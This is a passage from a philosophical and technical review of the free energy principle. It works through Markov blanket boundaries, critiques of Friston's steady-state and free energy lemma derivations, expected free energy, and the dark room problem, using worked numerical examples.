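Self-evidencing requires a boundary between a model with its evidence and the causes that the model infers, but this boundary need not enclose only a nervous system. Hohwy himself accepts that anything with the right organisation could minimise prediction error, including a brain combined with other equipment. He doubts that notebooks exchange predictions and errors with the brain in the way this would require, but a device that did exchange them would meet this requirement.

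Fabry (2017), in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary*, criticises how Hohwy arrives at the boundary. He reasons by analogy from explanations to brains, and she argues that the analogy cannot show that a purely internal reading of the theory is necessary. She prefers to allow several kinds of explanation, including ones that treat the interaction of body and environment as part of cognition. The burglar story supports her criticism. The evidence in that story is a footprint in the snow, so the snow is on the same side of the boundary as the hypothesis. To place the boundary at the sensory surfaces instead, Hohwy has to add that only activity in receptors counts as evidence for a brain. This is reasonable if we have already decided that the brain does the inferring.

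The same reasoning also applies further inside the brain than Hohwy would like. If we leave out the lowest level of the cortex, the remaining levels still explain their input and gain evidence from it, and the lowest level becomes one of their hidden causes. Each person would then contain many nested agents, as he admits.

Facchin argues that using Markov blankets to decide whether the mind extends into the world is circular. A simplified version of Otto's case shows how. Suppose the museum's location determines what is on the page, the page determines the signal at Otto's eye, and the signal determines the state of his brain. If we count only the brain as internal, the eye separates it from everything else. If we also count the eye, the boundary is the page, and if we add the page, the boundary is the museum's location. The mathematics gives a boundary for every choice of internal states,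 so we can't use it to decide which choice to make. Clark draws a more positive conclusion in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), arguing that living things have boundaries that are neither unique nor fixed, and that this favours an extended view of the mind.

Hohwy's solution is to rank the candidates by how well they minimise prediction error, or keep returning to a limited set of states, over the long run. He expects the nervous system to rank highest, because smaller systems cannot act enough and larger ones do not stay orderly for long. For example, someone who shoots a tiger forms a larger system with the gun, but only briefly. He concedes that giving priority to the neural boundary will take further argument of this kind.

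Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein apply the same standard in *The Markov Blanketed Mind* and reach the opposite conclusion. Blankets occur at many scales, from large molecules to organs and whole people. What counts as error for a creature over the long run depends on its body and the niche it develops in, so they put the blanket around at least the whole body. They include a spider's web because it extends the surface the spider uses to sense prey, and because the spider continually maintains it. They also include Otto's notebook, because he maintains it and his expectations would keep failing without it.

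Dependence alone cannot settle what belongs to the mind, since everyone depends on air and nobody thinks the atmosphere is part of their mind. But Hohwy's standard of keeping to a limited set of states seems to favour the body over the brain. The quantities that organisms hold within narrow limits, such as core temperature and blood sugar, are states of the body, which he places outside the boundary. Even his argument against the notebook first picks the "biological organism" over it, and only later narrows this to the organism's nervous system.

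## Extending the claim from brains to anything that persists

Friston's own version of the theory applies to more than nervous systems. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, argued that any system with a Markov blanket and stable long-run statistics will appear to infer the causes of its sensations and act to preserve itself. He thought such lifelike behaviour was almost inevitable wherever things interact over short distances. A cell qualifies because its surface separates inside from outside, but a candle flame is excluded because the gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern almost at once. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, extended the claim to every distinguishable thing, with blankets inside blankets from solar systems down to cities, brains and cells.

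If this argument works, self-evidencing follows from the physics of how things persist, so Hohwy does not need to assume that the brain only minimises prediction error.

### From random motion to gradients of surprisal

The derivation starts with an equation for how the states x of a system and its surroundings change over time:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

The flow, f, is the average direction of change at each point, and ω stands for random fluctuations with variance 2Γ. Suppose x is the difference between a person's core temperature and 37°C, in some convenient unit, with f = −x and Γ = 1. The temperature tends to drift back to 37°C while random disturbances push it away. After a long time, the probability of finding it at any given value stops changing. The resulting distribution is the steady-state density, p(x), which here is a bell curve centred on 37°C with a variance of one.

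In a steady state, the drift towards the peak balances the spreading from the fluctuations, so f(x) p(x) = Γ dp/dx. Dividing by p(x) gives f = Γ d ln p/dx. Surprisal, ℑ, is −ln p, so the flow is −Γ dℑ/dx and runs towards lower surprisal. In the example, surprisal is x²/2 plus a constant, its slope is x, and the flow is −x.

When there are several states, probability can also circulate without changing the density, as water can swirl in a basin while its level stays the same. The general formula therefore has two parts:

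f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x)

Here ∇ℑ is the gradient of surprisal and Q is an antisymmetric matrix, so Q∇ℑ is perpendicular to the gradient. This part of the flow, called solenoidal flow, moves the system along contours of equal surprisal. Friston compares the combined motion to a winding mountain path. The formula assumes Gaussian fluctuations with no memory and, in this simple form, that Q and Γ are the same everywhere.

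Surprisal here depends on how often the system occupies each state, whereas in the thermometer example it came from an agent's model, which could be wrong. The steady-state density now serves as the generative model. Reducing surprisal then means moving toward the states the system usually occupies, which a cup of coffee also does as it cools to room temperature.

### Adding a blanket and a belief

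Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, analyse a system simple enough to show the remaining steps. We can picture it as four rooms in a row, whose temperatures are η, s, a and μ, measured from a constant outdoor temperature. Each room exchanges heat with whatever is on either side of it, and random draughts disturb them all:

dη/dt = −η + s/2 + noise

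ds/dt = −s + η/2 + a/2 + noise

da/dt = −a + s/2 + μ/2 + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + a/2 + noise

With Γ = 1, there is no circulation, and the surprisal is ½(η² + s² + a² + μ² − ηs − sa − aμ) plus a constant. The flow in each room is minus the slope of this expression. The two middle rooms form a Markov blanket. Given their temperatures, the external room's expected temperature is s/2 and the internal room's is a/2, each with a variance of one.

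Friston found something "remarkable and curious" in the general formula. The flow of active and internal states does not depend on external states, yet the formula contains gradients of a surprisal that does. He resolved this by averaging over the external states. The surprisal of all four kinds of state is −ln p(s, a, μ) − ln p(η | s, a, μ). The gradient of the second term averages to zero, because the probabilities of the external states must always sum to one. If no circulation links the autonomous states, α, to the sensory ones, what remains is:

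f_α = (Q_αα − Γ_αα) ∇_α ℑ(s, a, μ)

Active and internal states therefore descend the surprisal of the system's own states, which Friston could describe as seeking evidence for the system's existence.

The last step introduces beliefs. Suppose each internal state μ stands for a density q over external states. Free energy then becomes:

F = ℑ(s, a, μ) + D[q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | s, a, μ)]

According to Friston's free energy lemma, F can replace ℑ in the equation for the flow. This generally requires the divergence to have zero gradient. Friston inferred from this that the divergence is at its minimum and q equals the posterior, so that internal states "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

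Friston supported the argument with a simulated primordial soup of 128 particles, each with its own chaotic chemistry and each influencing only its near neighbours. He labelled the eight most interconnected particles internal and worked out their blanket from the pattern of connections. The internal chemistry predicted how some external particles moved. For five of the 82 external particles, the prediction scored higher than for any particle in a control that ran their movements backwards in time. When he stopped the active, sensory or internal particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, the cluster broke up. The simulation shows that inside and outside were correlated and that the cluster depended on its own interactions, but Friston did not test whether inside and outside were independent given the blanket.

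### Sparse coupling and conditional independence

That omission matters because the literature defines a Markov blanket in two ways. Friston's 2013 paper formalises it as sparse coupling, in which internal and external states do not directly influence each other. Later papers define it as conditional independence in the steady-state density. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither property implies the other. In one of their four-variable systems, the internal and external states do not directly influence each other, but they remain correlated at about 0.15 once both blanket states are known. This can happen because the internal and external states both respond to past states of the blanket, which its present state does not fully record. In another of their systems, the internal and external states do influence each other directly, but the effects cancel, leaving them conditionally independent.

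Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply to an earlier version of this critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They accept the point, saying that the principle applies only to systems with both properties and that early accounts had not made this explicit. They then derive a form of flow that has both, by ruling out circulation between autonomous states (internal and active) and the rest (external and sensory). Internal and active states can still circulate with each other, as in the pacemaker activity that drives breathing, and so can external and sensory states, as when an eardrum vibrates with a sound.

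With this reply, the derivation holds for these systems but loses much of its generality. Short-range forces make coupling sparse, but if sparse coupling does not guarantee conditional independence, short-range forces alone do not make a blanket almost inevitable.

Friston's 2013 version was stricter because it allowed no circulation between any of the four kinds of state. Biehl and colleagues show that this restriction, together with sparse coupling, prevents sensory states from directly influencing internal ones and active states from directly influencing external ones. The states then form a chain in which external states influence internal ones only through the "active" states. It is doubtful whether "sensory" and "active" still mean anything in such a system. Friston and colleagues answer that such chains may be common, for example in cells whose active filaments lie just under the membrane,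 and that their more general formulation allows the direct influences.

### Beliefs that track nothing

Biehl and colleagues also disprove the free energy lemma as Friston first stated it. In their simplest counterexample, the active state a influences the external state with a strength of one half, and this is the only influence between states. The system has both sparse coupling and conditional independence. The expected external state is a/4, so the posterior changes with a. But q depends only on the internal state μ, which has no connection with a. The divergence between q and the posterior therefore changes with a, and the free energy F gives the wrong flow.

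A defender might dismiss this case because an isolated internal state is not much of an agent, but a second counterexample includes every direct influence that sparse coupling allows. A generalised lemma fails for it because the equation for active states requires the mean of the belief to change by −10.6 for each unit of μ, while the equation for internal states requires a change of 0.12. However, both systems have circulation between autonomous and external states, which Friston and colleagues now exclude.

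The four rooms have no circulation at all, and the lemma is true of them, but for a disappointing reason. Suppose the internal room stands for the belief that the external room's temperature has mean m and variance one, whatever the internal room's own temperature. The divergence from the posterior is then:

D = ½(m − s/2)²

The divergence does not depend on a or μ, so both gradients that the lemma requires to be zero are zero. For the same reason, changing a or μ cannot reduce the divergence. The belief never changes, and it can be arbitrarily wrong. If m is 10 and s is 0, the divergence is 50. Biehl and colleagues use this example to show that a zero gradient does not make the belief equal the posterior.

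The example supports a stronger conclusion. In the four rooms, the original lemma holds exactly only if the belief's mean, m, does not vary with μ, the internal state that is supposed to encode it. If m did vary with μ, the slope of D with respect to μ would include the product of m's slope and (m − s/2), which cannot be zero for every value of s.

Friston and colleagues reply that the size of the divergence does not matter, because if free energy exceeds surprisal by a constant, the two have the same gradients and predict the same motion. They admit that nothing guarantees a constant difference, but they are right about the motion, since the rooms behave identically whether we set m at 0 or 10. For the same reason, describing the motion as descent on free energy does not show whether the belief is accurate.

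Friston's work from 2019 onwards also contains a different version, in which q is the posterior by definition. The belief belongs to the expected internal state given the blanket, rather than to the internal state at a given moment, so inference appears only on average. Friston and colleagues compare this to how neuroscientists average many brain responses to the same stimulus.

Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to this version but consider it a different theory. The expected internal state is a function of the blanket, so it cannot carry more information about the outside than the blanket does. They therefore question whether the internal states are what hold the belief.

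This version has another difficulty in the four-room example. The expected internal temperature is a/2, while the expected external temperature is s/2. Two occasions with the same a but different values of s have the same expected internal temperature but call for different beliefs about the external one, so no map leads from the expected internal state to the belief. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, find that such a map does exist in many linear systems, whether or not they have a Markov blanket. However, their derivation needs at least as many internal variables as blanket variables, and the four rooms have one internal variable and two blanket variables.

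### How common the required systems are

Aguilera and colleagues also ask how often the other conditions hold. They study linear systems whose parts influence each other only weakly, because these are the simplest that can show the right behaviour and allow exact calculations. Write C_ηs for the strength with which a sensory state influences an external one, and so on. To second order, the dependence left between internal and external states once the blanket is known is proportional to:

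C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa

Some dependence therefore remains whenever a single blanket state influences both sides, unless the two terms cancel. If every coupling strength is 0.1, the remaining correlation is about 0.005, and treating the system as if it had a blanket introduces little error. The approximation gets worse as the coupling gets stronger.

Unwanted circulation is a more serious problem because it appears at first order. An active state that pushes on an external state creates circulation between them in proportion to C_ηa. Removing it at this order requires cutting the direct links from active to external states and from sensory to internal ones, and making every remaining link between different kinds of state equally strong in both directions. This again leaves a chain like the four rooms. Aguilera and colleagues object that living things depend on asymmetry, since an organism has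 to control what passes between it and its surroundings. They did not see how the more permissive form proposed by Friston and colleagues led to free energy minimisation, and expected it to have similar problems.

Suitable nonlinear systems may still exist. *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (2021) describes two chaotic systems coupled through one state each, and uses an approximation of the dynamics to identify internal and external states that are independent given the blanket. But one example does not show that such systems are common.

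### The average of the motion and the motion of the average

The second objection from Aguilera and colleagues would apply even if suitable systems were common. The derivation concerns the flow averaged over all possible values of the external states, with the blanket states held fixed. Friston's later papers treat this average as the rate at which the most likely external state changes, which is a different quantity.

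In the four rooms, the flow of the external temperature is −η + s/2. Given the blanket, the average of η is s/2, so the average flow is always zero. The most likely external temperature is also s/2, so it changes whenever a draught changes the temperature of the sensory room. Anyone who mistook the average flow for the rate at which the most likely temperature changes would wrongly predict that it never changes.

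Aguilera and colleagues found the same mismatch in simulations with coupling strengths of 0.1. To first order, the two quantities agree only if there are no random fluctuations and the blanket has no influence on the external states, as with an observer who never acts. They also consider the weaker claim that systems descend free energy only on average. Even the average flow can misrepresent what a system does. In their two-variable example, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it.

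Their paper drew two comments. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) acknowledge that earlier papers described the flow of the most likely state ambiguously, but argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret the gradients and minima of surprisal and free energy. In *Particular flows and attracting sets*, Heins (2022) concedes more, agreeing that the flow of internal states does not generally follow free energy gradients.

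Heins then looks for cases where it does, using linear systems with one external, one blanket and one internal state. If there is no circulation between the external and blanket states, the internal and blanket states together flow towards the line where free energy is lowest. This holds however strong the circulation is between the blanket and internal states, so the conditions are less restrictive than Aguilera and colleagues had thought.

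In the extra cases, however, circulation between the blanket and internal states also lets the external state influence the internal one directly, without going through the blanket. The blanket still separates the two statistically. Heins suspects that the result extends to systems with separate sensory and active states, where such direct influence need not occur, but does not prove it.

### A test on spots that reproduce

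Most of these arguments concern linear systems with a few variables. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested the blanket condition on something closer to an organism. In the Gray-Scott model, two chemicals diffuse across a surface, and one consumes the other to make more of itself. With suitable settings, the consuming chemical gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for food and die.

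Pearson simulated the model on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and used an algorithm to outline each spot, which had a typical radius of about 21 pixels. The internal state was the average concentration of the self-copying chemical in the spot's core, and the external state was its average concentration in a ring just outside. Pearson chose the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the outline, as the blanket. The main sample had 96,315 observations of spots from one long run, and Pearson used 2,500 shorter runs as a check.

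If the flux were a blanket, core and ring would be independent among spots with the same flux. But accounting for the flux weakened their correlation only from −0.24 to −0.19. Pearson also measured mutual information, which detects nonlinear dependence too and is zero only if two variables are independent. Accounting for the flux raised it from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

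The rise occurs because flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on either side of the outline, and if you know the difference between two numbers, learning one tells you the other. Flux is a collider, meaning a joint effect of two variables, and holding a collider fixed can create dependence between its causes. Pearson therefore tried holding fixed the concentrations at the outline itself, which lowered the mutual information by only 19%.

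A thicker boundary separated a spot's core from the field outside much better. When Pearson took into account a band of the surrounding field about as wide as a spot's radius, the dependence between the core and the field beyond the band fell from 0.173 nats to 0.005 or less. But the dependence also fell this way around disks placed where there was no spot, and a band of 16 pixels was enough for those disks, compared with 24 for the spots.

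This result partly supports Friston's 2013 argument, because short-range interactions did produce a region that almost completely separates inside from outside. But it counts against his assumption that this region coincides with a thing's surface. It also means that having a blanket does not distinguish a spot from any other patch of the field.

Pearson then constructed a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, as one might hope of an organism that makes inferences. But a simple measure of how far a spot's profile differed from the average profile also rose and fell this way, and its correlation with the free energy over the life cycle was 0.93. The equations for the chemistry contain no beliefs, so a sensible-looking free energy is weak evidence of inference.

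The test has limits. It used averages in place of the full internal and external states, although for fixed outlines the full states must be at least as dependent on each other as the averages are. It also covered only single moments, and a blanket's history might separate inside from outside better than its present state does. The chemistry is deterministic, whereas Friston's derivation assumes random fluctuations.

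### What survives of the state-based argument

*On Bayesian mechanics* (2023) states that anything that persists over time with a given structure must encode a model of its environment. The argument from steady states establishes only that if a system has a steady state, sparse coupling, conditional independence and no circulation between its autonomous states and the rest, its active and internal states drift down the surprisal of the system's own states. This result applies equally to the four rooms and to any cell that meets the conditions, and it does not require either to have accurate beliefs.

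In the core temperature example, the average surprisal in the steady state stays at 1.42 nats because random disturbances raise surprisal as fast as the drift lowers it. In any steady state, average evidence is constant, so "maximising" can refer only to the direction of the drift.

The model also cannot fail, because it is defined as whatever density the system settles into. In the thermometer example, a cold reading favoured a rival model in which the body had lost control of its heat. But a dead body that cools to room temperature and stays there also descends surprisal under its own steady state, and the derivation gives no reason to prefer the living body's density to the dead one's. To say that an organism gathers evidence of being alive, we have to specify in advance which states count as its own.

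A steady state is an awkward assumption for living things, because they grow, age and die. Friston and colleagues have since developed a derivation that drops this assumption and works with paths through time.

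## Planning, preferences and the dark room problem

Variational free energy, F, scores beliefs against readings that the agent already has, so it cannot compare plans. Parr and Friston show where it fails in *Generalised free energy and active inference* (2019). For past moments, F has its usual two parts, complexity and inaccuracy. A future moment has no reading for a belief to explain, so only the complexity is left:

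D[q(η | π) ‖ p(η | π)]

Here π is a policy, or sequence of actions. The formula compares the agent's belief about a future state with what its model predicts under that policy. If the agent's beliefs follow its model's predictions, every policy scores zero, whether it involves lighting a fire or lying down in the snow.

Past readings help an agent work out which policy it has been following. If the room has been getting warmer, the agent has probably been tending a fire, but this doesn't give it a reason to continue.

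### Expected free energy

The usual remedy is to average over the readings that a policy might bring. Expected free energy, E (most papers write G), is:

E(π) = Σ q(η, s | π) [ln q(η | π) − ln p*(η, s)]

The sum runs over future states and readings, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are under the policy. The star marks a version of the generative model in which the readings the agent prefers are the probable ones, so that p*(η, s) = p(η | s) p*(s). Substituting this, and assuming that the agent will update its beliefs correctly, gives:

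E(π) = −Σ q(s | π) ln p*(s) − Σ q(s | π) D[q(η | s, π) ‖ q(η | π)]

The sum on the left is the expected cost, which is the average surprisal of the readings under the agent's preferences. The sum on the right is the expected information gain, which is the average amount a reading would change the agent's beliefs. A policy therefore scores well if it leads to readings that the agent prefers or learns from.

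Information gain can also be written as a difference between two entropies, where entropy, H, is average surprisal. It is the agent's uncertainty about the reading, H[q(s | π)], minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the state of the world. Regrouping the terms gives:

E(π) = D[q(s | π) ‖ p*(s)] + Σ q(η | π) H[p(s | η)]

The divergence, called risk, measures how far the predicted readings depart from the preferred ones. The other term, ambiguity, measures how noisy the readings are even when the state is known.

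In the thermometer example, the sensor reads warm with probability 0.9 for a warm body and 0.2 for a cold one, and the agent's preferred probability for a warm reading is 0.83. Suppose a fire would give the body a 0.9 chance of being warm. The predicted readings then match the preferred ones, so the risk is zero and E is the ambiguity, 0.343. Without a fire, the chance is 0.1, the risk is 0.76 and the ambiguity is 0.48, so E is 1.24. The other formula, expected cost minus information gain, gives the same totals, with 0.456 − 0.113 for the fire and 1.34 − 0.10 without it. In the theory, a policy's probability is proportional to e^(−E), so the agent lights the fire with probability 0.71.

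Parr and Friston illustrate information gain with a simulated maze. One arm, equally likely to be the left or the right, probably holds a reward, and a cue in a third arm shows which. Visiting the cue yields 0.69 nats of information about which arm that is. Trying the left or right arm first would yield about 0.37 nats, if the wrong arm still holds the reward one time in ten. The agent goes to the cue and then to the correct arm. An agent that cared only about ending up with the reward would do the same, because the cue raises its chance of finding it from 0.5 to 0.9.

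### Preferences as prior beliefs

The theory treats p*(s) as a prior belief about what the agent will sense. Parr and colleagues' simulated mouse starts out expecting to choose correctly and receive milk, and it infers that it will take the actions that lead to that outcome. Any reward function u(s) over sensory readings can be turned into such a prior by setting p*(s) proportional to e^u(s). The expected cost then falls exactly as the expected reward rises.

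A mouse that learns the milk has run out should stop expecting it, but may still want it. In *What Do Predictive Coders Want?*, Colin Klein (2018) argues that purely predictive theories have serious trouble accounting for motivation. He allows that the free energy principle might avoid this trouble, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real creatures.

This objection applies less to the formula for E than to the claim that preferences are beliefs. The formula contains two distributions over readings. Evidence should change q(s | π) but not p*(s), because otherwise an animal shut in a room without food would learn to expect no food and lose its reason to look for any. The theory therefore still has something that works like desire. The objection does count against the claim that the theory needs only beliefs, since a distribution that evidence must not change is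 a belief in name only.

A preference about sensor readings is also different from a preference about the world. Holding a hot-water bottle against the sensor guarantees a warm reading, whatever the state of the body. The risk is 0.19 and there is no ambiguity, so E is 0.19. Lighting a fire has an E of 0.34, so the agent prefers the bottle, even though it only changes the reading. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) defines preferences over states instead. If the agent prefers its body to be warm with probability 0.9, E is 1.76 for the bottle and still 0.34 for the fire, so the agent prefers the fire.

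Torresan and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly studied how to set an agent's preferences. They compared four agents learning to navigate a simple grid. The agents differed in how strongly they preferred the goal and in whether they also had intermediate goals. Those with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the world.

### The dark room

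If agents minimise surprisal, it seems they should find a dark, quiet place and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in it. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation, in which Thornton presents it as a dilemma. Surprisal depends on how an agent interprets its situation. A football fan who finds the players running around the edge of the pitch can remove the surprise by deciding that this is an athletics meeting. If agents can interpret things however they like, the claim that they reduce surprisal is true by definition. But if surprisal depends only on how often each sensation occurs, without any interpretation, they should shut out sensation altogether.

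Friston replies that the entropy of sensations, H(s), differs from their average surprisal under the agent's model, H(s | m). A dark room has a low H(s), but an agent whose model predicts a rich environment will find it surprising and leave, while animals that have evolved to live in caves will stay. Friston admits that this is a tautology and compares it to one in natural selection, where creatures are here because they are fit and are fit because they are here. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) goes further and calls the problem a misapprehension about the word "surprise". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) gives the same answer in terms of E, adding that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

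A small example shows how much this answer depends on the model. Suppose the dark room never contains food, foraging finds food half the time, and the agent can always tell whether it has found any. Ambiguity is then zero, so E equals the risk.

| Probability with which the agent expects food | Option | Expected cost | Expected information gain | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Dark room | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
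| 0.9 | Foraging | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | Dark room | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | Foraging | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

An agent that expects food with probability 0.9 forages, and one that expects it with probability 0.1 stays in the dark room. The two options tie at a probability of 0.2, but would tie at 0.5 without the information gain. Curiosity therefore makes more agents forage, though the choice still depends on the prior. Friston is right that the room can be surprising even though its sensations have no entropy. Critics object that this answer comes from a number the theorist supplied.

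The theorist also cannot simply take this number from an animal's habits. An animal that normally eats one day in ten would have a daily probability of eating of 0.1. The room would then have the lower E every day, and the animal would starve. Its prior would have to concern something else, such as its energy reserves or the time between meals.

Clark worries in the same conversation that the theory is too accommodating, because it fits a huge range of lifestyles and ways of thinking. He considers it an empirical question how much of the human mind the principle explains directly and how much depends on accidents of evolution and culture. Thornton replies that the principle requires these other influences but cannot explain them.

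The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the problem in a 2020 letter. According to *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), Sun and Firestone argue that the standard answers could make the theory untestable and empty. In their view, saying that people find a dark room surprising may only redefine "surprising". They also deny that people leave dark rooms only to learn things that will be useful later, and give riding rollercoasters and reading poetry as counterexamples.

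Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) answer in *Controlled optimism* that optimistic predictions drive action. A hungry animal predicts that it will be fed and acts to make the prediction come true. This would explain why it doesn't just lower its expectations. But in the example above, an optimist is an agent whose prior is 0.9 instead of 0.1, so the theory still needs to explain where the optimism comes from. Evolution is the obvious candidate, though whether survival can ground an agent's values is a larger question.

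Seth and colleagues rely on information gain instead. An agent that wants to keep prediction error low over the long term must reduce its uncertainty now, so it will leave the room to explore even if this raises its prediction error for a while. They concede that this may never explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail but, like Friston, they hold that experiments test particular models and not the principle itself. If biologists fixed an animal's prior for food from independent evidence, the example would predict whether it forages, but a failed prediction would count only against that prior. Critics can therefore still call the principle empty. Information gain also stops motivating an agent once it has learned all it can about its surroundings, and then only its preferences can keep it out of the dark room.

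### Treating future readings as hidden variables

An agent that uses free energy (F) for perception and expected free energy (E) for planning needs some reason to minimise both. Supporters usually argue by reductio. Suppose an agent that minimises free energy did not expect to choose policies with low expected free energy. It would infer that it was going to choose other policies and act on that inference. It would then not be an agent that minimises free energy, which contradicts the starting assumption.

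Parr and Friston offer a way to do without this argument. Their generalised free energy, G, treats future readings as hidden variables, so the agent has beliefs about them just as it has beliefs about hidden states and about its own policy. When a reading arrives, the belief about it becomes certain, and that moment's contribution to G becomes ordinary F. Each future moment contributes:

G(π) = D[q(η | π) ‖ p(η | π)] + risk + ambiguity

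This is E plus the complexity term from the start of the section. Perception and planning now minimise the same quantity, and preferences are part of the generative model, as priors over future readings. The agent no longer needs a separate prior belief that it will choose policies with a low E. (This version of G works in discrete time steps, unlike the one in the later lemma about internal paths.)

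Because preferences now affect beliefs about future states, those beliefs become optimistic. Parr and Friston give the example of shopping for ingredients, which makes sense only if you believe you will eat dinner. The complexity term measures how far the agent's optimistic beliefs differ from what its model predicts, and so favours policies that lead to preferred outcomes while keeping that difference small.

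In the maze, an agent minimising G behaved almost exactly like one minimising E. But before moving, the agent minimising E expected to go to the cue and stay there, while the agent minimising G expected to go on to an arm that might hold the reward. This difference in expectations gives "optimistic predictions" a precise meaning, and in principle researchers could look for it in animals. It also makes Klein's worry more pressing, because what the agent wants now changes what it expects.

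### Is expected free energy a free energy?

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that E is not simply variational free energy extended into the future. F compares the generative model with the belief an agent holds after a reading. They argue that a natural extension should do the same, and they call it the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = Σ q(η, s | π) [ln q(η | s) − ln p*(η, s)]

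E instead uses q(η | π), the belief the agent holds before the reading. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that E is FEF minus the expected information gain. Like F, FEF is an upper bound, in this case on the expected cost, which is the surprisal the agent expects under its preferences. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, E is never more than the expected cost, so lowering E can move it further from the quantity it was supposed to bound.

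Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information gain is built into E and does not follow from minimising free energy. Their claim that an agent minimising FEF would explore as little as possible is too strong, because they show in their appendix that FEF equals the expected cost if the agent's beliefs are exact. Such an agent does not avoid information, but it places no value on information for its own sake.

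Minimising E can conflict with maximising expected evidence, which matters for self-evidencing. Suppose an agent that expects food with probability 0.9 can use either a feeder that always works or one that fails one time in ten. The reliable feeder has an expected surprisal of 0.11 and offers no information, so E is 0.11. The unreliable feeder has an expected surprisal of 0.33, but its information gain is also 0.33, so E is zero. An agent minimising E therefore chooses the unreliable feeder, which gives it less food and, on average, less evidence for its own model. If the agent instead expects food with probability 0.999, it chooses the reliable feeder.

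G has the same problem. If future readings were ordinary hidden variables, the formula would contain the agent's joint belief about states and readings. Parr and Friston instead use separate beliefs about each, which they say produces the exploratory part of G. With the joint belief, the information gain would disappear, leaving only complexity and expected cost. They also state that G is an upper bound on expected surprisal, but the foraging example contradicts this. If the agent's beliefs follow its model's predictions, the complexity is zero and G is 0.51, while the expected surprisal is 1.20.

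This weakens the appeal to curiosity in the dark room debate. In their reply to Sun and Firestone, Seth and colleagues write that the exploratory terms arise naturally from the mathematics and are not an ad hoc addition. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley co-wrote that reply, which appeared in the same year as their objection.

Millidge and colleagues suggest replacing E with the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires:

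D[q(η, s | π) ‖ p*(η, s)]

They call this the free energy of the expected future. It contains the same information gain as E, and they infer that it leads to the same exploration. But they also note that it equals E minus the ambiguity, which leaves only the risk. Suppose a body is equally likely to be warm or cold, and the agent can consult either a perfect sensor or one that gives random readings. Each would read warm half the time. With the preferred probability of 0.83 for a warm reading, both sensors score 0.29 on the new measure, although the random one is useless. E is 0.29 for the perfect sensor and 0.98 for the random one. So E better distinguishes useful readings from noise, even though its derivation is less secure.

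### Putting curiosity into the priors

More recent work keeps ordinary variational free energy and changes the generative model. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, presents a derivation that draws on papers from 2025 and 2026. The model's predictions about the future are multiplied by a preference prior over states and by two "epistemic" priors:

p(π) ∝ exp(H[q(η | π)])

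p(η) ∝ exp(−H[q(s | η)])

The prior over policies favours policies that leave many future states possible, and the prior over states favours states that give precise readings. F contains the negative logarithm of each prior, which turns the exponentials in the priors into the entropy terms needed to make E. Minimising F therefore makes policies with lower E more probable, with further adjustments for complexity and habit.

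De Vries concludes that planning with E needs no principle beyond variational inference. The algebra is correct, but it resolves the objection only for agents with these particular priors. These priors are also unusual because they depend on q, the belief the agent is still inferring. An agent with ordinary priors would minimise F without seeking information for its own sake.

De Vries gives a physical reason to expect curiosity in large agents. In an agent made of many smaller ones, random fluctuations tend to average out, so the larger agent responds almost deterministically to what it senses. The remaining uncertainty is about the environment, and the agent can act to reduce it. If this is right, curiosity depends on how noisy an agent's internal dynamics are, not on its preferences.

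## How internal paths that minimise generalised free energy maximise evidence

The argument from steady states did not show that internal states encode accurate beliefs, and it applied only to systems whose long-run statistics stay the same. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) offer a different derivation, based on a system's whole path through time instead of its states. They call a thing together with its Markov blanket a particle, whatever its size. They prove that the internal paths of one kind, the strange particle, minimise a generalised free energy, G, and conclude that a strange particle gathers evidence for its own generative model, citing Hohwy's self-evidencing brain.

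The proof holds under its assumptions. The conclusion that internal paths maximise evidence is less secure, because these paths can only fit beliefs to the input a particle already has, and that input becomes more probable only if action changes it.

### The surprisal of a path

The derivation starts from the same equation of motion as before, dx/dt = f(x) + ω. If we know where a path starts, only the fluctuations are left to chance, so the probability of a path is the probability of the fluctuations that would produce it. These have a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. At each moment, they therefore add to the path's surprisal in proportion to their square:

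ω²/4Γ, where ω = dx/dt − f(x)

The most probable path is the path of least action, on which the fluctuations are zero and the system simply follows its flow.

In the core temperature example, f = −x and Γ = 1. Suppose a person is one unit above 37°C. On the path of least action, their temperature drifts back to 37°C. To stay one unit too warm, their body would need a constant push of one. Over four units of time, that push adds 4 × ¼, or one nat, to the surprisal, so the path of staying warm is about 2.7 times less probable than the drift back.

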